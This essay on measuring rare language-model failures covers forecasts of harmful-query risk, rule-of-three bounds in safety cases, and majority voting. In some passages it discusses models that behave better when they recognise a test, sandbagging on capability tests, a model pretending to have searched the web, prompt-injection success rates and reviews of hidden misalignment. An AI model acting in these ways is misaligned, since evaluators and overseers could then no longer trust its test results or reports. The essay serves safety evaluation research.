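Most of the experiments used requests for 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each, and the researchers divided these into small tests and larger simulated deployments. They ran the queries on two Claude models from 2024 and on versions of both from before safety training.

Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries from a test of 900 were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Over all combinations of test and deployment size, this fell to 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. For comparison, they tried a *log-normal* method, which fits a bell curve to all scores instead of a line to the top ten. Its average error was 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250.

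If 72% of the forecasts had an error below 1 but the average error was 1.7, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. In absolute terms, the average error was less than 2 percentage points, so most of these misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, such as a forecast of one in a billion when the truth was one in a trillion. Still, a developer with a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of the bad ones, and the method does not yet come with a margin of error.

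The direction of the errors also matters, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line through the top ten was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. It tends to forecast too high, which is better for safety but will cause some false alarms.

The method did better in a smaller and more realistic experiment. The researchers sampled at least 100 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key term that useful instructions would contain. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. One reason may be that these probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for error when it is measured in powers of ten. In cases where none of the first 100 queries worked more than half the time, the researchers also forecast whether any other query would, and they were right 75% of the time.

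### What the forecasts assume

Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same pool, so both sets had the same distribution. Real users may ask different things from testers, or their questions may change after the release. Angell and colleagues successfully used a similar method to forecast the worst of a set of unseen queries, but their forecasting task was even easier. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings, 30% for the test and 70% for the deployment, so most requests had rewordings in both parts, and the deployment was only a little over twice the size of the test.

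The estimated failure rate can depend heavily on the distribution of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. They generate the prompts as random strings of tokens with the help of a second language model, so that other researchers can reproduce the distribution exactly. When they changed the second model, the probabilities changed substantially. They present their results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as estimates of how often such answers will occur in use.

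The second assumption is that ten points can describe the tail. This assumption fails for the system with concentrated risk. If one prompt in 1,000 fails 1% of the time and the others never fail, a test of 1,000 prompts will contain no bad ones 37% of the time. The ten highest scores would then show no sign of the risk, and the forecast would be that the system is safe. The golf-ball problem suggests that such jumps do happen. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to reach the extreme tail, and that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in it. They also never forecast a deployment more than about 1,000 times the size of the test, since checking the result would have cost too much. A forecast for a billion queries from a test of 1,000 would extrapolate 1,000 times further.

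*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more precise estimates of elicitation probabilities would improve these forecasts. That would help with noise in the ten points, but not with a bad prompt missing from the test.

The third assumption is that users do not adapt. The simulated attackers wrote all their queries in advance, but a real attacker can read a refusal, work out what triggered it and change the next attempt. Because they are searching for the worst prompt instead of drawing prompts at random, they may find in 50 attempts what random drawing would find in a million. These forecasts are therefore better suited to accidents and casual misuse than to determined attacks.

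### Predicting success over many attempts

A related problem is predicting pass@k for a large k from a small number of runs, for example to forecast how often a persistent user would eventually get a harmful answer.

Researchers have often plotted pass@k against k on logarithmic scales and extended a straight line to larger k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that such lines could be badly wrong and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The slope at small k may not continue at large k. The estimates for different values of k also all come from the same runs, so ten points on the graph contain much less information than ten separate experiments would.

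Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how the success rate varies from prompt to prompt. They assume that it follows a *beta distribution*, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, which they fit to the number of successes on each prompt. They then average $1-(1-s)^k$ over this distribution, where $s$ is the success rate. They also devote more of their runs to the prompts with the fewest successes, because these determine what happens at large $k$. In tests on harmful requests, mathematics and programming, their predictions were the closest to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem.

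The method shares some of the limits of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. It assumes that every attempt on a prompt has the same chance of success, so it doesn't account for attackers who learn from their failures. Kazdan and colleagues could not check it on success rates below 1 in 10,000, and the true distribution of success rates across prompts may not follow a beta distribution.

The prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the shape of the distribution matters. A beta distribution that matches the success rates for one attempt (4.7%) and 100 attempts (63%) gives 27.5% for ten, somewhat below the measured 33.6%, and predicts 84% for 1,000. A distribution in which 37% of the scenarios are immune and the rest are equally vulnerable fits all three measured rates, but predicts that the rate will still be 63% at 1,000 attempts. More attempts would be needed to tell which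 is right.

### Forecasts from past conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use real prompts, so they don't have to invent realistic ones. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. An automated grader counts how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occur, and the researchers use these rates to forecast the new model's behaviour after release. Once the model is released, they grade real conversations in the same way to check the forecasts.

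They tested this on four GPT-5-series releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. The three older comparisons were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. When the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in 7 of 13.

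Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. But the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, their largest error from using old conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. This supports the assumption that future queries will resemble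 past ones, at least from one version of a chatbot to the next. It provides little evidence about a new product, or about a model with new tools that were unavailable in the old conversations.

Models can often recognise an artificial test and may behave differently in one, which is another advantage of using real conversations. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

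Few people outside the company can make such forecasts, because outside evaluators generally have no access to users' conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, still small enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one. WildChat may work less well for other companies' models because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

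Very rare failures can still go undetected. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. Even the search for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations could reliably find only those that occurred more than once in 35,000. It could have missed a new problem that occurred once in 100,000 conversations, a rate that would produce ten failures a day in a service with a million requests a day.

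The simulation also generates only one response per conversation, so it estimates the average $p$ but not how the risk is distributed across prompts. A developer could learn this with little extra compute by rerunning the conversations that failed. If the average is 1 in 100,000, a million simulated conversations would produce about ten failures. If the risk is concentrated in prompts that fail 1% of the time, running those ten conversations 100 more times each would produce about ten more failures. If the risk is spread evenly, the same 1,000 runs would almost certainly produce none.

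## What repeated runs can prove in a safety case

Forecasts of rare failures start from observed failures or measured probabilities. A developer writing a safety case may have only a test that the model passed every time. Such a result puts an upper bound on the failure rate, though it can't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

If each of $n$ independent runs has failure probability $p$, the chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

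$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. By this rule, 3,000 clean runs support a claim that $p$ is at most 0.1%, and 300 support a claim that it is at most 1%. Attacks on Claude Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would try, up to 2.3% of scenarios could still be vulnerable.

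The 95% confidence level describes the test method. If the model's failure rate $p$ were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of 3,000-run tests would finish without a failure. That isn't the same as a 95% chance that $p$ is below 0.1%, which also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

The rule applies only to tests without failures, though a tester can permit a few failures in exchange for more runs. It also assumes that the developer tests once. Suppose a model's true failure probability is 0.1%, and after each failed test the developer makes a change that doesn't affect this probability and tests again with 3,000 new runs. Within 14 attempts, the developer has about an even chance of getting a test without failures to put in the safety case.

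### Many runs of few prompts

A tester can reach 3,000 runs by asking 3,000 different questions once each or 100 questions 30 times each. The second test supports a much weaker claim. If a model always fails on 3% of the questions that patients ask, a random sample of 100 questions has about a 5% chance of including none of them. So even if the model passes every run of the second test, it could still fail almost every time on up to 3% of patients' questions.

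The bound on the average failure rate depends on how often a bad prompt fails, which a test with no failures can't measure. The table gives 95% bounds for 100 prompts with 30 clean runs each, assuming that all bad prompts fail equally often and the others never fail.

| Chance that a bad prompt fails on one run | Highest possible share of bad prompts | Highest possible average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
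| 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 0.31% |
| 1% | 11% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.10% |

With 3,000 different prompts, the last column would be 0.10% in every row, so a developer making a claim about the average should use each run on a new prompt. Repeated runs are better for claims about individual prompts, since 30 runs of a prompt without a failure limit its failure probability to about 10%, while one such run hardly limits it.

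Different prompts can also be too similar to count as independent tests. If a language model writes 3,000 questions from 30 templates, and the assistant's mistakes depend mainly on the template, the 3,000 questions may provide little more evidence than 30 would.

### Failures that the grader misses

If the grader misses a share $m$ of failures, the tester sees failures at a rate of only $(1-m)p$. The rule of three limits this visible rate, so the bound on the true rate is

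$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound from 3,000 clean runs, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

To estimate $m$, a tester can plant answers with known mistakes among the others. By the rule of three, a grader that catches all 60 planted mistakes probably misses no more than 5% of similar mistakes. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, though.

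Repeated runs help catch failures that the grader would otherwise miss if its misses are random. If a prompt fails on all 30 runs, a grader that randomly misses half of all failures would almost certainly catch at least one. But if the grader can't recognize a particular drug interaction, it will pass the same bad advice all 30 times. If the grader always misses the failures on half of the bad prompts, the 3% bound on bad prompts would rise to 6%.

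### A sample argument

The pharmacy's medical assistant from the warfarin example could have a safety argument like this one.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the pharmacy's website, at most 1 in 1,000 answers about medicines leaves out a warning that the patient needs. |
| Evidence | The assistant answered 3,400 different questions once each. The grader, which catches 90% of missing warnings, found none. |
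| Calculation | 3 / (3,400 × 0.9) = 0.098%, with 95% confidence |
| Assumptions | The test questions match what patients ask. The runs are independent. The grader really does catch 90% of failures. The pharmacy uses the same model version, reasoning effort and tools as the testers. |

If the test questions do not match real use, the bound applies to the wrong population. Suppose 5% of patients ask about herbal remedies and the test has no such questions. The assistant could fail every one of those patients, an overall failure rate of about 5%, and still pass. The choice of questions matters just as much when a developer compares two models. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

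If the runs are not independent, the test provides less evidence than 3,400 independent runs would. For example, the testers might have written the questions by filling each of 34 templates with 100 sets of details. In the worst case, the test could not then rule out that the assistant nearly always fails on up to 9% of the templates the testers could have used. Stored answers cause a similar problem in tests that repeat their prompts, because 30 runs that return the same saved answer provide only as much evidence as one.

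An error in the grader's estimated detection rate changes the bound directly. If the grader detected 45% of mistakes instead of 90%, the bound would be about 0.2%, and the evidence would no longer support the claim. More runs could make up for the lower rate if the misses were random, but not if the grader always missed a whole type of mistake.

If the pharmacy's version differs from the tested one, the calculation may hold only for the tested version, which no patient uses. The versions can differ even if nobody decides to change the model. For example, the pharmacy might lower the reasoning effort (the setting for how much the model reasons before answering) to save money, or connect the assistant to patients' order histories. Differences of this kind caused most of the error in OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking.

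A test report can document the number of runs and the settings. It is harder to show that the tests match real use, and they can stop matching it after release, so the pharmacy would need to keep checking a sample of real conversations.

### Claims that a model is dependable, and claims that it is unable

The pharmacy claims that its assistant is dependable. Developers also make the opposite type of claim, that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an *inability argument* and gives the example of a model that could not help anyone carry out cyberattacks.

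Variation between runs weakens both types of claim, and averaging over runs hides the problem by making the model look safer than it is. Occasional failures undermine a claim that the model is dependable, so that claim needs worst-of-k. A claim that the model is unable to do something dangerous needs pass@k, with the dangerous act counted as success, because even an occasional success undermines it. If a model can write a working attack program in 1% of its attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting one, although a single-run average of 1% would make the model look nearly harmless.

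An inability claim requires many test runs. Suppose a developer wants to claim that an attacker who makes $K$ attempts at a task has at most a 5% chance of success. The success rate per attempt must then be no higher than about $0.051/K$, and by the rule of three, the tester needs roughly $58K$ runs without a success to support that. For 100 attempts, this means about 5,800 runs of one task. Few developers could run a task that many times if it takes an agent hours, but they could make each run more informative by giving the model hints that an attacker would not have, because a model that still fails with the hints is less likely to succeed without them.

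How well pass@k measures danger also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer can run 100 programs and see which one works, but someone with 100 laboratory procedures may have no easy way to tell which is correct, in which case pass@k would overstate how much the model helps. Pass@k is still the safer measure when nobody knows how well attackers can check.

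If a model clearly has a dangerous ability, the developer needs an argument other than inability. Barrett and colleagues describe a *control argument*, in which safeguards prevent the model from causing harm, and a *trustworthiness argument*, in which the model can cause harm but will not. Both are claims of dependability, since one lapse can refute them. As models become more capable, developers will have to replace more of their inability arguments with these, and a few clean runs will no longer be convincing.

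### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 set out the classical limit on what tests can prove about software. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, examined targets such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting this rate would take three billion hours without a failure by the rule of three, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 340 years.

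They also pointed out how little a good record predicts. If every value of $p$ was equally plausible before the test, the chance that a system with $n$ clean runs will complete another $n$ is

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

After 3,000 clean runs, the next 3,000 have only about an even chance of all being clean. A deployment with a million requests a day would handle 3,000 requests in under five minutes.

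Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program, then combining the outputs by vote, would not solve the problem. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would rarely fail together. But separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that particular versions fail independently would require as much testing as showing that the whole system was safe.

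Testers can avoid part of this limit with language models, because they can run thousands of copies at once instead of waiting for flight hours to accumulate. At the price Broadwater gives for short refusal tests on mostly small models, three billion answers would cost about $250,000. Grading that many answers at WebCompass's cost of $4.66 per result would cost $14 billion.

Even a large number of runs can't prove the test's assumptions, which have to be as reliable as the claim. To claim a failure rate of one in a billion, testers would have to show that practically no patient will ask a type of question missing from the test. Nobody can know that about a public chatbot. For most deployments, testing can support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, but not one in a billion.

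### Adding other evidence to the tests

One reply to Littlewood and Strigini is that developers usually know something about a system before they test it. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a method from software reliability research for using such knowledge without overstating it. The developer makes only a limited claim in advance, namely a confidence $\theta$ that $p$ is no higher than some small value $\varepsilon$. The method then assumes the worst about everything the developer did not specify. After $n$ clean runs, the confidence that $p$ is at most $q$ is no lower than

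$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-q)^n}$$

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant checks every answer against a database of drug interactions, and this makes engineers 90% confident that $p$ is at most 1 in 100,000. After 3,000 clean runs, they can be at least 99.4% confident that $p$ is at most 1 in 1,000. Their minimum confidence that $p$ is at most 1 in 10,000 is only 92%, barely above the 90% they had before the test. Raising that minimum to 95% would take about 8,300 clean runs, compared with 30,000 by the rule of three.

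Engineers can run fewer tests only because of their prior confidence, so they have to justify that confidence with something other than the same tests. An ordinary program can at least be free of faults, and a mathematical proof can sometimes show that it is. For a language model, a separate check on its answers is probably a better source of confidence than anything known about the model itself.

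Another option is to use *hierarchical models*, which divide questions into groups, such as doses and interactions, and estimate a failure rate for each group, drawing on results from related groups where data are limited. The version with imprecise probabilities starts from a range of prior beliefs, so it also produces a range of results. If patients start asking more about doses, the tester can reweight the groups without new runs. This reduces the reliance on test questions matching use, but only for groups that the test includes. A group with few questions can also look safer than it is because related groups did well.

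Users of *Assurance 2.0*, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, examine the whole argument for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons it might be wrong. They then either answer each defeater or change the system. A defeater for the pharmacy's argument would be that the test has no questions about herbal remedies. Barrett and colleagues recommend also giving outsiders the explicit goal of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

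Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to be true for its conclusion to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives nearly the same answer.

The pharmacy's argument has the same weakness. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four assumptions, and the statistical bound also has 95% confidence, the product is only 77%. Unlimited test runs would make the statistical part certain but raise the product only to 81%. Combining the two types of confidence this way is rough, but it shows that most of the doubt comes from the assumptions. After the first few thousand runs, the money would be better spent on checking the grader or collecting real questions.

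Barrett and colleagues admit that such numbers are hard to obtain. They had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities, which makes the exercise easier for another reviewer to repeat. However, models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. AI developers must also decide for themselves how much checking is enough for a given level of risk, because they have no equivalent of the engineering standards that specify this for cars and aircraft.

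Feakins and colleagues would say that the pharmacy's argument should start with a risk assessment, not test results. In safety engineering, a safety case grows out of this assessment, in which engineers identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and then control and monitor it. The pharmacy would first ask how a patient could come to harm, which might lead to a rule that a pharmacist must approve every answer about warfarin. That rule could prevent more harm than another 3,000 runs. Without a risk assessment, Feakins and colleagues warn, safety cases can become "paper safety", documents that merely approve decisions already made.

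Feakins and colleagues also question why AI developers use safety cases at all. Developers often cite the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, but that record gives no reason to trust a case that leaves out the methods those industries rely on. Some AI safety researchers have argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of building a case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence.

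This criticism is persuasive about the process, but less so about how much evidence developers can get from the early stages. An aircraft engineer can calculate the stress on a turbine blade from its design, but nobody can calculate from a training recipe how often a model will fail to mention bleeding. AI developers therefore have to rely on tests more than aircraft makers do. Feakins and colleagues are still right that developers can reduce a hazard before testing begins, for example by changing the training data so that a model learns less about weapons.

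### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose it recognises a share $a$ of the test runs as tests and always behaves well in those, even when it would otherwise have failed. Only the remaining runs are informative, so the bound becomes $3/(n(1-a))$, just as it does when a grader misses failures. If the model recognises 99% of the tests, 3,000 clean runs give the same bound as 30 clean runs that it doesn't recognise. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean runs can bound its failure rate in use.

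Recent models sometimes behave differently when told they are being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an experiment with a task designed to tempt agents into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a similar difference existed between a safety test and real use, the test would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about five.

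Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. A correct description of the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, and an incorrect one shifted them in the opposite direction. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. One possible reason is that an agent that thinks the test measures persistence will treat a warning as an obstacle to get past.

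These two findings can be reconciled. The line that peralice added revealed the test and also stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, which gave the model a reason to behave well. On this reading, a model's behaviour in a test depends on what it infers the testers want, so a test can make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

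Anthropic has published some figures on how common test awareness is in its latest models. It used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model regarded a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. A second model then scored the evidence. Such signs appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot adjust for any distortion in the test results.

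Test awareness can also undermine inability claims. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Pass@k would then be low no matter how many runs the tester made.

A model could also misbehave so rarely that tests would miss it, even if the model didn't recognise them as tests. A model that misbehaved in one run out of 100,000 would get through 3,000 independent runs without a failure 97% of the time. The Claude Fable 5.1 system card includes a test of whether a model could misbehave too rarely for pre-release testing to catch.

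### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a leading developer makes such an argument. One part concerns *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first numbered claim in that part is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and is unknown to Anthropic.

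Four arguments support this second claim, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its assessment of their behaviour. They meet part of the criticism by Feakins and colleagues, because some of the evidence comes from training instead of final tests. The structure also differs from the seven-part fragment that Barrett and colleagues studied, in which the conclusion failed if any one part was false. Several separate arguments can make a claim more convincing than any one of them alone. However, the four may share a weakness, because if models hide misalignment when they recognise a test, earlier models may have hidden it too. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

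METR (2026) had already raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which is the chance that the assessment would detect misalignment if it existed. The model's awareness of being tested might reduce this sensitivity. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned. A clean result lowers this to about 1% if the sensitivity is 90%, but only to about 5% if it is 50%. Repeating the assessment helps little if the model hides its aims each time.

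In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) gave METR's opinion of the newer report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

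Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic is essentially an inability argument, which might not hold for a more capable model. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they did, the next model would need stronger evidence of dependability, which METR found to be the weakest part of the case.

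## Ways to reduce variation, and which risks they leave

Running more tests shows a developer how often a model fails but doesn't reduce the failures. Several methods can reduce them, and nearly all work better on intermittent failures than on systematic ones.

### Majority voting

The simplest method is to ask the model the same question several times and return the most common answer. If each of $k$ independent samples has failure probability $p$, and $k$ is odd, the majority is wrong with probability

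$$\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

With three samples, this is $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$.

| Chance that one sample fails | Majority of three fails | Majority of nine fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

*Odds Law* (2026) identifies this pattern as Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a large jury is almost always right if each juror is right more than half the time, and almost always wrong if each is right less than half the time. Voting takes many samples when the failure probability is close to one half. At 40%, it takes about 65 samples to bring the error down to 5%.

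For the imaginary model that fails 10% of the time on every task, taking a majority vote over three samples would raise the average from 90% to 97% and pass^8 from 43% to 80%. The imaginary model that always fails the same tasks would stay at 90% despite using three times the compute.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows the same split in real data. The open model GPT-OSS-120B judged nine times whether a coding agent had met each requirement on a list. On the 80.2% of requirements where it was usually right, a vote of seven runs was right 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, a single run was right 10.5% of the time and a vote of nine was never right. The 0% is automatic, because the researchers used the same nine runs to sort the requirements into these two groups. The 10.5% is more informative, because it means most of these errors were close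 to systematic before any voting.

Average accuracy can rise despite this damage. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on 198 hard science questions. Voting raised their average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other, with drops of up to 47 percentage points. The averages still rose because a few questions had large gains.

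Better models have fewer questions on which most of their samples are wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. Averaged over five benchmarks, the models got fewer than half of their eight samples right on 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with reasoning on.

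However, reasoning also made the remaining errors more alike. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, that chance rose from 30% to 49%. The two effects roughly cancelled. On those problems, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Giving more weight to confident answers was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark.

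Majority rule is also a poor choice when one type of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a medical assistant leaves out a needed bleeding warning in 40% of its answers. A majority of three would leave it out 35% of the time, but a rule that shows the warning if any of the three answers contains it would leave it out only 6.4% of the time. That rule also produces more false alarms. If the assistant adds an unnecessary warning in 10% of its answers, the rule would show one 27% of the time.

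### Averaging, and longer reasoning

Instead of voting, software can average the probabilities that a model assigns to each option across samples. Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, using 320 samples for each GPQA question and averages of up to 32 samples. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples averaged, as expected from theory, and the bias did not change. Averaging can therefore remove only the share of error that comes from variance, which is the error-incoherence. If that share is half, averaging four samples removes 37.5% of the total error, and no number of samples can remove more than 50%. Averaging does not amplify mistakes as voting does, but a product that must give a single answer still has to pick the top option, which amplifies them again.

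A developer can instead use the extra compute for one longer chain of reasoning, but larger reasoning budgets barely reduced error-incoherence in tests by Hägele and colleagues.

In medicine, the better choice seems to depend on how hard the question is. Oh, Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies* (2026), using two medical models with 7 billion parameters. In the parallel version, the model wrote several answers and software chose among them by a vote that slightly favoured short answers. In the sequential version, the software added the word "wait" after each answer to prompt the model to revise it.

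On the easiest test, which asks for a yes, no or maybe based on a research abstract, parallel answers worked better and repeated revision lowered accuracy. As one model made more revisions, it reached the correct answer at some point more often but ended on it less often, so it was revising correct answers into wrong ones. On the hardest exam questions, the same model did best with revision alone. A single long chain worked best for medical calculations. Parallel answers were much faster because a server can generate them at the same time, and speed matters in an emergency department.

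The researchers then added a comment to the prompt in which another physician recommended a wrong answer. Accuracy fell, especially when the comment came from an "expert". Extra computing recovered most of the lost accuracy on easier questions but not on the hardest ones. A misleading prompt pushes every sample in the same direction, so a vote does little to correct the error. The study measured average accuracy, so it does not show how much either approach would raise a worst-of-k score.

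### Disagreement as a warning

A developer can also refer a case to a person whenever the samples disagree, instead of accepting the majority answer. Suppose that 10,000 patients ask the warfarin question and the assistant leaves out the warning in 5% of its samples. With one sample each, about 500 patients miss the warning. If the assistant answers each patient three times and sends the case to a pharmacist whenever the answers differ on the warning, the pharmacist sees about 1,425 cases and only one or two patients miss it. But if the 500 failures come from patients whose wording makes the assistant fail every time, the three answers always agree, so the pharmacist sees no cases and all 500 patients miss the warning.

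On questions that the model usually gets wrong, this rule is still safer than voting. If each sample has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, while all three samples are wrong only 22% of the time.

Althoubi measured how well agreement among eight samples separates correct answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, the measure Rabanser and colleagues applied to agents' stated confidence. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. With reasoning on, agreement scored 0.92 and 0.94 for the two Qwen3 models on one mathematics benchmark, and 0.81 and 0.83 on four other benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

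These figures combine errors that are easy to detect with errors that agreement cannot reveal. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Althoubi reports that, in their results, a detector based on how much the samples differ in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models made as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or more. Althoubi also cites work by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The 48% is rough because the data came from students who did not record the exact model version.

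In some uses, nearly all errors are of this kind. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individuals would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and using five runs instead of one did not improve representation of the worst-served group of voters.

Sending a case to a person helps only if the person does better than the model. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a paper on AI systems that settle bets on real events, describes the ideal rule as handing over a case when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's probability for its best answer. It also warns that reading a model's reasoning may not improve the person's judgement. A pharmacist may get more use from a note that one answer in three left out the warning than from the model's reasoning.

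### Checks by a second model or a rule

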